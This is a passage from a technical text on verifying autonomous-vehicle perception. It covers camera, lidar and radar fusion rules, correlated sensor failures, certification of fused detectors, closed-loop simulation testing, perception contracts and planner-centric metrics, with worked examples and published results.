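| Either sensor | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0199 | 0.0189 |
| Both sensors | 0.0199 | 0.0189 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |

With three independent sensors, a two-out-of-three rule would bring both error rates down to about 0.0003.

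SMIRK requires both sensors, so it can't brake for a pedestrian whom the radar misses.

The fusion rule also determines whether a proof about one detector is enough to guarantee the fused result. If the system accepts an object that either sensor reports, a proof that the camera detector finds a pedestrian also shows that she is on the fused list. If it requires both reports, we also need a proof that the lidar detector finds her.

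### Fusion that overrules the sensor that is right

Real systems often use more complicated rules that favour one sensor. Zhong and colleagues studied Openpilot, a driver-assistance system that combines camera and radar detections of the vehicle ahead. Its default rule, in the version they tested, worked as follows:

1. If the car is moving very slowly and the radar reports something close, use the closest radar object.
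2. Otherwise, if the camera's confidence is not above 50%, report that there is no vehicle ahead.
3. Otherwise, use the radar object that best matches the camera's. If none matches, use the camera's.

In one simulated crash, a cyclist cut in 2.9 m ahead of the car. The radar put the cyclist at 3.9 m, but the camera's confidence was only 13.5%, so the system reported nothing and the car hit the cyclist. In a second crash, another car blocked the road and the camera's confidence was 49.9%.

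Except at very low speed, a system using this rule misses at least as many vehicles as the camera does, however good the radar is. The radar can improve the distance estimate, but it adds no redundancy against misses.

Zhong and colleagues searched the CARLA simulator for crashes that sensor fusion might have caused, then reran each one with a fusion rule that always used the sensor closest to the truth. They counted a crash as a fusion error if it no longer happened in the rerun, and found more than 150 such errors. No real car could use this rule, because it needs to know the truth, but the reruns show that in these cases one sensor had good enough information to avoid the crash.

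Always trusting the radar would cause other problems. For example, the system might never overtake a slow car that the radar picked up in the next lane. Zhong and colleagues instead modified a fusion method based on a Kalman filter so that it also considers vehicles moving towards the car's lane. This avoided 137 of 182 distinct errors. They tested it on crashes found with the older rules, so the result doesn't show how many new errors the modified method would cause.

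#### Learned fusion in 2025 and 2026

Fusion networks have no written rule giving one sensor priority, but training can make them rely more on one than the other. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) altered one sensor's data at a time. They tested three depth-estimation networks and two object detectors, CRN and RADIANT, which both fuse learned features. The table shows mAP on nuScenes, with the change from the clean score in brackets.

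| Input | CRN | RADIANT |
|---|---|---|
| Camera test: clean | 0.473 | 0.363 |
| Camera test: strongest Gaussian blur | 0.353 (−25%) | 0.272 (−25%) |
| Radar test: clean | 0.575 | 0.380 |
| Radar test: 70% of points removed | 0.559 (−3%) | 0.370 (−3%) |
| Radar test: distance errors of 200% | 0.530 (−8%) | 0.365 (−4%) |

The clean scores differ between the two tests, so only the percentages are comparable. Zhou and colleagues describe the detectors as comparatively robust to radar attacks, but another reading is that the detectors barely use the radar. Their explanation supports this reading. They say that such detectors commonly propose objects from the camera image first and keep only the radar points that fit those proposals. Openpilot's rule has the same weakness.

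The drop of 25% may also understate the problem, because Zhou and colleagues blurred images from only the front camera, one of six on nuScenes cars. Under the strongest setting of nearly every camera attack, both detectors levelled off at about three quarters of their clean score, as we would expect if they had lost almost all detections in the front view and the other views were unaffected. If so, the intact radar made up for very little of the loss.

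Systems that combine cameras with lidar tend to depend on the lidar. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) injected sensor faults into Baidu Apollo, a self-driving system that processes camera and lidar data with separate networks before fusing them. They generated 100 simulated scenarios for each fault and counted a violation only if the car drove safely in the same scenario without the fault. Violations included collisions, blocking other road users, traffic offences and failing to reach the destination.

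Tilting the camera caused an average of 0.6 violations, while tilting the lidar caused 95. A broken camera lens caused 34.2. The camera was intact in the lidar tests, but the fusion couldn't use it to correct the lidar's wrong distances. A search algorithm chose the fault settings that caused the most trouble, so these counts aren't failure rates for ordinary driving.

Training can reduce a detector's dependence on one sensor. *MambaFusion* (2026) randomly switched sensors off during training, with a probability of 0.15. The detector kept 85.2% of its mAP without the camera and 67.3% without the lidar. Without such measures, a fused detector with one faulty sensor often does worse than a detector using a single working sensor, according to *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025). *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports that common methods of merging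 camera and lidar features perform substantially worse when one sensor's data are missing or corrupted.

A useful test for any fused detector is to corrupt each sensor in turn and compare the result with a detector that uses only the other sensor. If the fused detector does worse, adding the corrupted sensor has made it vulnerable to that sensor's faults.

### Mismatched times and boxes

Fusion requires matching detections of the same object, which the sensors may have recorded at different moments. A pedestrian 0.5 m wide who crosses at 1.5 m/s moves 0.15 m in 0.1 seconds. Two perfect boxes recorded that far apart, seen from the front, have an IoU of 0.35/0.65, or 0.54. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the IoU falls to 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and a rule that requires 0.5 would reject the match.

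If the fusion rule accepts a report from either sensor, the planner receives two pedestrians instead of one. If the rule requires both sensors to report the same object, the planner receives none, although both detectors found the pedestrian.

A spinning lidar scans different parts of the scene at different times, so no single capture time applies to the whole frame when comparing it with a camera image. On real recordings in *CATS-V2V* (2025), pairing frames by their nominal timestamps matched 39% of objects at an IoU of 0.5. Using the time the lidar hit each object raised this to 59%.

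Fused networks have the same problem with their features. *AsyncBEV* (2026) reports that the accuracy of two camera-lidar detectors fell dramatically when their inputs were 0.5 seconds apart. Its method estimates how objects are moving and shifts the features to a common time. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that delaying the lidar by a single frame cut detection mAP by up to 88.5%, and that delaying the camera by three frames cut a tracking model's accuracy score by 73%. Each image and scan in these tests can be perfect on its own, so verifying each sensor's data separately would not reveal the problem.

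Matching can also fail when the timing is right. In another of the Openpilot crashes, the camera overestimated the distance to the car ahead. The radar had a nearly correct reading of that car, but its reading of a vehicle in the next lane matched the camera's wrong estimate better. The system used the other vehicle's data and braked too slowly.

### One cause that affects both sensors

Strong light can disrupt a camera and a lidar at the same moment by overexposing the image and saturating the lidar's receiver. Tian and colleagues found that combining these faults greatly increased the number of violations in simulations of Apollo. They tried to reproduce some of these violations with a real vehicle, using a powerful flashlight for the light and cardboard boxes for other road users. The car failed in 92% of the strong-light cases on average, compared with about 80% for a tilted or displaced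 lidar and about 60% for camera faults. They tested ten cases per fault, five times each, and chose only cases that had already failed in simulation.

An attacker can deliberately create a common cause of failure across sensors. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) describes a 3D-printed object whose shape made a self-driving system's camera and lidar perception both fail to detect it. Before this, people usually argued that an attacker couldn't fool all the sensors at once.

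Later research has mostly studied single sensors. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving perception and found that only a few examined fusion. They also simulated an attack that combines an infrared laser with false lidar signals to create an object that isn't there. This attack defeats a rule that requires both sensors to detect an object, just as the printed object defeats a rule that accepts a detection from either. The simulation shows that the attack could work in principle, but not how hard it would be to carry out on a road.

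### COMMIT: certifying a fused detector

In *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) presented what they describe as the first certification method for camera-lidar fusion. It covers changes to the car ahead rather than noise on each pixel. In one set of tests, that car turns by up to 30° either way, and in the other, its distance varies between 10 and 15 m. Each change affects the image and the lidar points together, as it would on a road.

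COMMIT uses median smoothing, so the guarantee applies only to the smoothed detector. It works in three steps:

1. Divide the range of angles or distances into small steps of 0.1° or 0.01 m.
2. Run the detector on 1,000 noisy copies of the image and lidar points at each step.
3. Calculate how much the image and the points can change between steps, and choose percentiles of the noisy results that allow for this change.

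With M_x and M_p for the largest changes to the image and the points, and σ_x and σ_p for the noise added to each, the lower percentile is

Φ(−√(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²))

If the image can change by 0.3σ_x and the points by 0.4σ_p, then √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 and the method uses the 31st percentile. The image and the points have separate noise levels because pixel values and distances have different scales.

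The tests used 62 simulated scenarios for each kind of change. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the guarantee holds over the widest range. "Detected" means the detector reports the car with a confidence of at least 0.8, and "placed" means the box keeps an IoU of at least 0.5.

| Detector | Sensors | Turned up to 30°: detected | Turned up to 30°: placed | 10 to 15 m: detected | 10 to 15 m: placed |
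|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The table only partly supports Huang, Li and colleagues' conclusion that fused models are more robust than single-sensor ones. CLOCs is the only detector with a guaranteed box position over the full ranges, but for turns the camera-only detector has a higher detection figure. For turns of up to 20°, the lidar-only detector keeps its box in place in 100% of scenarios, compared with 69.4% for CLOCs. FocalsConv has no detection guarantee in any scenario once the distance range reaches 10 to 13 m.

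Some of the certified figures of 0% reflect real failures, and others come from loose bounds. For turns of up to 15°, in every scenario a search found an angle at which FocalsConv's box fell below an IoU of 0.5. For turns of up to 10°, the same search found no failure in the smoothed detector, but the certified figure was still 0%. SECOND's zeros for detection depend on the score threshold of 0.8, because its boxes were often in the right place but had low scores.

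A braking system needs detection and position guaranteed in the same scenario, but the two guarantees are also separate. Of the 62 scenarios, CLOCs has guaranteed detection in 31 and guaranteed position in 33 for the full range of turns, but it might have both in as few as two.

The certificates hold with 95% confidence. They rely on an assumption about how images and lidar points change within each small step, which Huang, Li and colleagues checked by experiment. The certificates cover one car in a simulator, with both sensors working. They don't show what happens when one fails, so they aren't evidence that the sensors fail independently.

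### What would support a claim of independence

Using different types of sensor isn't enough evidence that their detection errors are independent. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* tested networks on simple three-dimensional digits seen from different directions and found that independence can't be assumed even when the networks use different data. Traffic scenes are very different from these digits, but there are reasons to expect the same of real sensors. A distant or half-hidden pedestrian is hard for different types of sensor to detect, and networks trained on data from the same roads may lack the same examples.

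The most direct evidence of what sensor fusion adds is a count of joint misses over independent encounters. A camera and a lidar that each miss 1% of 10,000 pedestrians should both miss about one of them if their misses are independent, and about 11 if a tenth of each sensor's misses share a cause. A test that rejects independence at five or more joint misses would be wrong less than 2% of the time in either case. Among the pedestrians the camera misses, the lidar should miss 1% if it is independent and about 11% in the shared-cause example.

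Counting the pedestrians that both the camera and the lidar miss requires reference labels from another source, such as a fixed roadside camera or a test with known pedestrians. If people label the recordings from the same camera images and lidar points, the labels will also omit any pedestrian who shows up in neither. Checking each sensor against the other can't reveal these joint misses either.

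The count needs to be broken down by rain, darkness, glare and distance, because an average can hide dependence, as the weather example showed. Rare conditions will probably need deliberate testing. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) provides a toolkit with 94 simulated faults for cameras, lidar and radar, which can occur in bursts of consecutive frames. The paper places hardware, calibration and software faults under ISO 26262 and interference from the environment under SOTIF, so a claim of independence needs evidence under both. Simulated faults can show that a shared cause matters, but not how often it occurs.

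An engineer should also list everything the two channels share, such as a power supply, a clock, a mounting bracket or training data. A shared clock can introduce the timing errors described above into every frame.

Finally, the second sensor has to be working. Possenti and colleagues point out that fusion can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it. If the lidar in the first example failed unnoticed for 1% of driving time, the joint miss rate would be 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.0002, which is about double the 0.0001 expected from independent misses. The car therefore needs to check each sensor without relying on the fused output.

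## Testing the whole chain against the requirement

Open-loop testing replays a recorded drive through the chain, so the chain's output cannot affect the images. If the software under test would have braked, the car in the recording keeps its speed anyway, and later frames show views that the tested car would not have had. In closed-loop testing, the chain's output controls a real or simulated vehicle, and the vehicle's movement determines the next image.

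An early error can take a vehicle to places where its perception is worse. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that uses a camera image to estimate a taxiing aircraft's heading and distance from the centre line. On test images from near the centre line, the network put the aircraft in the right position band 84% of the time. In the band furthest to the left, it did so 25% of the time, probably because most of its training images came from aircraft that followed the line. A recording of a good pilot would contain few images from that band, but an aircraft steered by the network can end up there because of the network's errors.

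### Searching a simulator for failures

The most common closed-loop method is to run the chain in a driving simulator and look for settings that make it fail:

1. Describe the scenario with a few numbers, such as the car's speed, the pedestrian's distance and the light.
2. Run the whole chain in the simulator.
3. Calculate a safety margin, such as the gap between the stopped car and the pedestrian. A negative margin is a collision.
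4. Let a search algorithm pick new settings close to those with small margins, and repeat.
5. Rerun each failure with one stage replaced by the truth, to find which stage caused it.

Zhong and colleagues followed this pattern when they searched for fusion errors in CARLA. The braking example shows why a search is better than random trials. Suppose the detector misses the pedestrian for ten frames in a row, one more than the car can tolerate at 50 km/h. The tracker needs three detections in a row, and the car keeps braking once it has started.

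| Detections before the streak | Frame in which the tracker reports her | Gap when the car stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 1.7 m |
| 1 | 14 | 0.3 m |
| 2 | 15 | None; the car hits her at about 13 km/h |
| 3 or more | 3 | 15.6 m |

If the streak can begin in any of the first 15 frames, only one of the 15 starting points leads to a collision. When a search begins with no detections, the gap shrinks and the third try finds the collision. If it begins with a late streak instead, the gap is a comfortable 15.6 m everywhere, which gives the search no direction to follow. Searches should therefore start from several different settings.

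Finding no failure in the tested settings doesn't prove that the system is safe in the others. Păsăreanu and colleagues make this point about VerifAI, which can find counterexamples to a system's safety but can't guarantee it. The simulator's images also differ from a real camera's, so a detector may fail on one and not the other.

### Stop signs that the detector missed and the car obeyed

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, avoided the image problem by measuring the detector on a real road and simulating the rest. They wanted to know whether printed patterns that hide a stop sign from a detector also make a car drive past it. They tested three published attacks on four detectors, in five combinations:

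1. They printed the altered signs at full size, put them at the roadside and filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m.
2. They ran the detectors on the video and calculated the detection rate in each of nine distance ranges, using at least 400 frames for each rate.
3. In the simulator, they deleted the sign from the detector's output at random, at the measured rate for the car's current distance.
4. The remaining detections went to a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from Baidu Apollo and a standard controller. The car drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs for each result.

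Averaged over the nine ranges, the attacks hid the sign between 5.2% and 71.2% of the time. The car never crossed the stop line.

The 71.2% is only about five points above the result for the clean sign, which the same detector, YOLOv2, missed about 66% of the time by the same average. YOLOv2 never found even the clean sign beyond 20 m, and between 10 and 20 m it found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 m to brake, so the tracker must have the sign before the car gets that close. Between 15 and 20 m, YOLOv3 still detected the sign 90.4% of the time under one of the attacks.

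Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to focus on the critical distances, from where the detector first detects the sign to where the car must brake.

| Detector and attack | Sign hidden, all distances | Sign hidden, critical distances | Runs in which the car crossed the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% at 25 mph |
| YOLOv2, redesigned | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% at 25 mph |
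| YOLOv3, original | 53.3% | 33.8% | 0% at 25 and 30 mph |
| YOLOv3, redesigned | 70.4% | 65.6% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLOv5, original | 41.0% | 26.6% | 0% at 25, 30 and 35 mph |
| YOLOv5, redesigned | 62.3% | 57.4% | 10% at 25 mph (after a further change), 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

Averaged over all distances, the redesigned attack on YOLOv5 hid the sign less often than the original attack on YOLOv2, but only the YOLOv5 attack made the car cross the line. Such an average is therefore a poor guide to the car's behaviour.

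The zeros for the original attacks are weaker evidence than they look, because ten runs without a violation are compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. The simulation also deleted detections independently in each frame. At low miss rates, this produced fewer of the long streaks of misses that delete a track than clustered misses would.

The outcome also depended on settings outside the detector. For the original YOLOv5 attack at 35 mph, Wang and colleagues varied the braking and the tracker settings. With hard braking at 6 m/s², the car never crossed the line. With gentle braking at 3.4 m/s², it crossed in 20% of runs when the tracker confirmed a track after 4 detections and deleted it after 6 misses, and in 50% when the tracker needed 3 detections and 5 misses.

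The results were different for pedestrians, where an existing attack that prints a pattern on a T-shirt caused a collision in about 47% of runs without redesign and about 82% with it. The result for the original stop-sign attacks is therefore no reason to dismiss per-frame failures in general.

### Signs that a production car remembers

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, moved from simulation to real cars, testing four models on sale in the United States. The cars' software is secret, so they built the attacks on two public detectors and hoped that the same patterns would work on the cars. They tested all 30 combinations of three attacks, two public detectors and five pairings of car and sign type, three times each, at 5 mph on a rooftop car park. An attack succeeded if the car didn't display the sign when the driver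 needed it.

Every car displayed every clean sign. Of the 30 attack combinations, 28 had no effect and two worked every time, both against the same car's recognition of the stop sign. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the average reported in the original papers for attacks carried over to other detectors was 51.6%.

To find out why, they showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds. An ordinary tracker would have deleted it within a few seconds, but these cars apparently store a sign's position until they pass it.

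Memory changes how per-frame failures add up. Suppose the car's approach has m stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and an attack succeeds in each stretch with probability x. Hiding a sign has to succeed in every stretch, and making a false sign appear has to succeed only once:

hidden sign = xᵐ

false sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, these are 3% and 97%. When Wang and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to measured rates, the success rates of three hiding attacks fell from per-frame averages of 56.8%, 87.1% and 47.5% to 6.6%, 45.1% and 5.2%. The formulas treat the stretches as independent and multiply their rates, so they probably overstate the drop if an attack that works in one stretch tends to work in the next.

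The road tests don't show that memory made the attacks fail. The one car without this memory resisted every attack on it, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. The attack patterns may not have suited the other cars' detectors. The low speed also helped the cars, because an approach from 50 m takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph but 4.5 seconds at 25 mph.

With this memory, a few missed detections in a row barely matter for a sign, but one false detection can last until the car has passed the spot. This kind of memory suits stationary objects, so the result doesn't apply to pedestrians.

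### A perception contract worked by hand

Simulations test a controller with particular errors. A perception contract allows a proof about every error up to a stated size. Mitra and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines a contract as a map M that gives, for each true state of the system, the set of outputs perception may produce. The work has three steps:

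1. State how wrong the estimate may be in each situation.
2. Prove that the controller keeps the system safe for every estimate within that limit.
3. Measure how often the real perception stays within it.

A simple contract to try for the braking example is that the distance the controller reads is always within 25% of the true distance. The car travels at 50 km/h and processes 10 frames a second. The controller starts to brake at the first frame in which it reads a distance of 30 m or less, and keeps braking until the car has stopped.

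1. The car needs 16.08 m to brake and covers 4.17 m before the brakes act, so the controller has to give the command at least 20.25 m from the pedestrian.
2. When she is 24 m away or closer, the controller reads at most 1.25 × 24 = 30 m. It therefore brakes no later than the first frame within 24 m.
3. The car moves 1.39 m between frames, so it is still at least 22.61 m away in that frame, which leaves 2.36 m to spare.
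4. One frame without a reading uses up 1.39 m of this, and two would use 2.78 m. The contract therefore needs a second clause: from 24 m inwards, there must never be two frames in a row without a reading.
5. The controller reads 30 m or less only if the true distance is at most 40 m, so the car never brakes for a pedestrian further away than that.

The first clause translates into a requirement on boxes. If the car estimates distance from box height, a box that is 20% too short puts the pedestrian 25% too far away. An IoU of at least 0.8 with the true box rules out larger errors, so a single-frame proof at 0.8 covers the first clause for the images in its perturbation set, but a proof at the usual 0.5 does not. If a tracker runs between the detector and the controller, the contract applies to the tracker's estimate, and the box proof is only part of the evidence.

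A contract also lets an engineer test with recorded data, because it relates only the true distance to the distance the controller reads, and the proof already accounts for what the car does next. The recordings must cover every state the car could reach and have reliable reference distances. If 3,000 independent encounters contain no breach of the contract, the breach rate is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, and so is the collision rate in encounters of the same kind.

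A breach of the contract doesn't have to mean a crash. If the controller read distances 30% too long, it would still brake at 21.7 m or more, and the car would stop in time. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) write in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that the method's weakness is that a contract can't quantify the system's safety when perception breaks it.

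*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports that earlier work built contracts from data for lane keeping and automatic landing, and used them to prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane. It also uses a contract in reverse, to find all the true states that could have produced a given observation. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) presents case studies on landing. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) instead allows TaxiNet's estimates to be arbitrarily wrong and looks for the assumptions that would make the taxiing system safe.

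### Replacing the detector with its error rates

Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated a failure probability instead. They replaced TaxiNet and its camera with a table of how often the network makes each error:

1. They sorted the aircraft's true position into five bands and its heading into three.
2. On 11,108 labelled images, they counted how often each true band led to each estimate. Such a table of counts is called a confusion matrix.
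3. They divided each count by its row's total. For example, 4,748 of the 7,035 images with a straight heading produced the right estimate, which gives a probability of 0.675.
4. They wrote the controller and the aircraft's movement as simple rules: each estimate leads to an action, and each action leads to a new state.
5. The program PRISM combined these into a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. It then calculated the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 m from the centre line or turns more than 35° away from it.

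The first two steps can be calculated by hand from the published numbers. The aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight ahead. The network's errors make the controller turn right with probability 0.27, turn left with probability 0.12 and go straight otherwise. After a right turn, the aircraft is to the right of the line and points right, and the controller turns right again with probability 0.037. The second right turn takes the heading past 35°, which is a failure, so the probability of failing this way within two steps is 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%. The same failure to the left has a probability of about 0.000005, because the network recognises a left heading 96% of the time and a right heading 52% of the time.

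Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a check that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. About 82% of the images pass, and heading accuracy on those rises from 70% to 76%. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row. In their model, aborting is very unlikely. With a limit of ten, the chance that the first ten images all fail is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But the model assumes that images fail independently, and low sun on the taxiway could easily spoil ten in a row.

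They state that all of this assumes the test images are independent samples from the conditions the aircraft will meet, and that those conditions don't change. Watson and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, tested what happens when the light changes. They split the images into bright and dark ones. The network's heading accuracy was 91% on the bright images and 54% on the dark ones. The table gives the highest failure probability over 40 steps for an aircraft that has at least a 0.9 probability of starting on the line and pointing straight along it.

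| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 0.030 |
| Bright | Dark | 0.323 |
| Dark | Bright | 0.368 |
| Dark | Dark | 0.551 |
| Bright and dark images pooled | Pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled model, which draws a new light condition at every step, is ten times too pessimistic for a bright day and much too optimistic for a dark one. Watson and colleagues also give a rule for light that changes unpredictably. If every 20-step stretch, in any light, fails with probability at most ε and leaves the aircraft in a state from which the same bound holds for the next stretch, then the probability that at least one of k stretches fails is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For ε = 0.05 and ten stretches, this bound is about 40%, so a small risk per stretch can add up to an unacceptable one.

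Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, had already shown how to get from a confusion matrix to the probability that a system meets a temporal logic requirement. Their later work, *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (2023), adapts the method to object detectors. The example is a car that must stop at a crosswalk if a pedestrian is waiting and must not stop otherwise. They changed the confusion matrix in two ways:

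- There is a separate matrix for each range of distances, because a miss at 10 m and a miss at 60 m have different consequences.
- The matrix counts whether the detector reports what the planner needs to know ("there is a pedestrian"), not whether it finds every pedestrian.

Suppose three people are waiting, the detector misses each with probability 0.2, and the car stops if the detector finds any of them. An ordinary matrix records a 20% miss rate, but if the misses are independent, the detector misses all three with probability 0.008. The new matrix counts whole groups, so it measures that probability directly, without assuming independence. Using a YOLOv3 detector and nuScenes data, Badithela and colleagues found that the new matrices gave less pessimistic results for the whole system.

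Their matrices leave out detections where the labels show no object, on the grounds that a well-labelled dataset should contain few of them. This omission is serious for this requirement, because a falsely detected pedestrian on an empty crosswalk makes the car stop when it must not. The example also assumes that the pedestrian stands still and that the car knows where she is.

None of these models includes the detector's previous error in its state, and in the crosswalk model the car acts on each frame's result without a tracker. Applying them to the braking requirement would mean adding the tracker's match count and the last frame's result to the state. This increases the number of states but lets the model represent streaks of missed detections.

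### Scoring errors by their effect on the planned path

A planner-based metric is a cheaper substitute for a closed-loop test. It runs a planner twice on the same recorded scene, once with the true objects and once with the detector's, and compares the plans. The best-known one is Planning KL-Divergence (PKL), from *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020). Its planner is a neural network trained on nuScenes that outputs a probability for each position the car might occupy in the next few seconds. For each future moment, PKL calculates

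D = Σ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) )

where p is the distribution with the true objects, q is the one with the detected objects, and the sum runs over positions x. It then adds up D over the moments. A perfect detector scores 0.

Suppose a pedestrian is in the car's lane, and the planner stops with probability 0.9 and drives on with probability 0.1. If the detector misses her, these probabilities swap, and D = 0.9 · ln 9 − 0.1 · ln 9 = 1.76. If it misses someone behind a fence, the plan doesn't change and D is 0. mAP would count the two misses equally. But a false pedestrian on an empty road also gives 1.76 if it swaps the probabilities the other way, so a needless stop and a collision can get the same PKL.

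*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) found that PKL and mAP ranked three detectors in the same order overall but diverged in particular situations. For MEGVII, mAP was 0.49 when the car stood still and 0.51 in the lowest speed band, while PKL rose from 0.13 to 1.35. Part of that rise may come from the planner, which has no route and therefore no information about whether the car is about to turn.

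The main objection to such metrics is that the score describes the detector together with one planner. A team whose car uses a different planner can't assume that the same errors matter. The paper that introduced PKL says that its planner is only one possible choice. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) raises the related problem that the formula assumes some randomness in the controller or the data. If a planner always stops when given the true objects and always drives on when given the detected ones, D is infinite, no matter how slowly the car is moving.

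The alternatives also have drawbacks. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) proposes TIP, which measures how errors change the planner's costs as well as its final choice. In one of the paper's examples, false objects close to the car changed the costs greatly but barely changed the path, so PKL hardly changed. However, TIP depends on its planner even more than PKL does. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) avoids planners and weights each object by how critical it is to the car, but somebody has to choose the weights. *EPSM* (2025) combines errors on objects and lanes into one safety score, but the paper states that the score can't guarantee a vehicle's safety.

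These metrics help with choosing between detectors and finding recorded scenes worth testing in closed loop. Checking a braking requirement requires knowing the time of the first report and the length of each streak of misses, which none of the metrics gives.

### What to verify again after a change

A change to one stage usually affects that stage and everything after it, while evidence about earlier stages still holds. The frame rate is an exception because the requirement depends on it. At 5 frames a second, the 14 frames of the braking example become 7, and the longest tolerable miss streak falls from 9 frames (0.9 s) to 2 (0.4 s). Under the contract worked out above, the car would move 2.78 m between frames, and even one missing reading would be too many. Changes to the planner or the brakes also matter, as the stop-sign simulations showed, and require a new controller proof and new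 closed-loop runs.

| Change | Verify again | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Detector (weights, head, export format or numerical precision) | Single-frame proofs; threshold calibration; miss streaks; false tracks; joint misses with other sensors; the contract's breach rate or the confusion matrix; closed-loop runs | The requirement; the proof that the controller is safe within the contract |
| Confidence or NMS threshold | Proofs that include post-processing; miss and false-box counts; miss streaks; false tracks; joint misses; breach rate; closed-loop runs | Proven bounds on the raw output (a box proven to score at least 0.70 passes any threshold up to 0.70); the controller proof |
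| Tracker or its settings | Frame limits that depend on the confirmation count; late reports; deleted and false tracks; identity swaps; breach rate; closed-loop runs | Single-frame proofs; recorded detections, if they include every box the new tracker uses; the controller proof |
| Sensor (a new camera, lens or mounting, or a sensor added or removed) | Sight distance; detector tests and proofs on data from the new sensor; timing between sensors; the fusion rule; joint misses; breach rate; closed-loop runs | The controller proof, if the contract stays the same |
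| Frame rate | Frame limits; miss streaks in seconds; confirmation count and retention age; the filter's noise settings; latency; the contract and its controller proof; error models; closed-loop runs | Single-frame proofs; miss rate per frame, if exposure and resolution stay the same |
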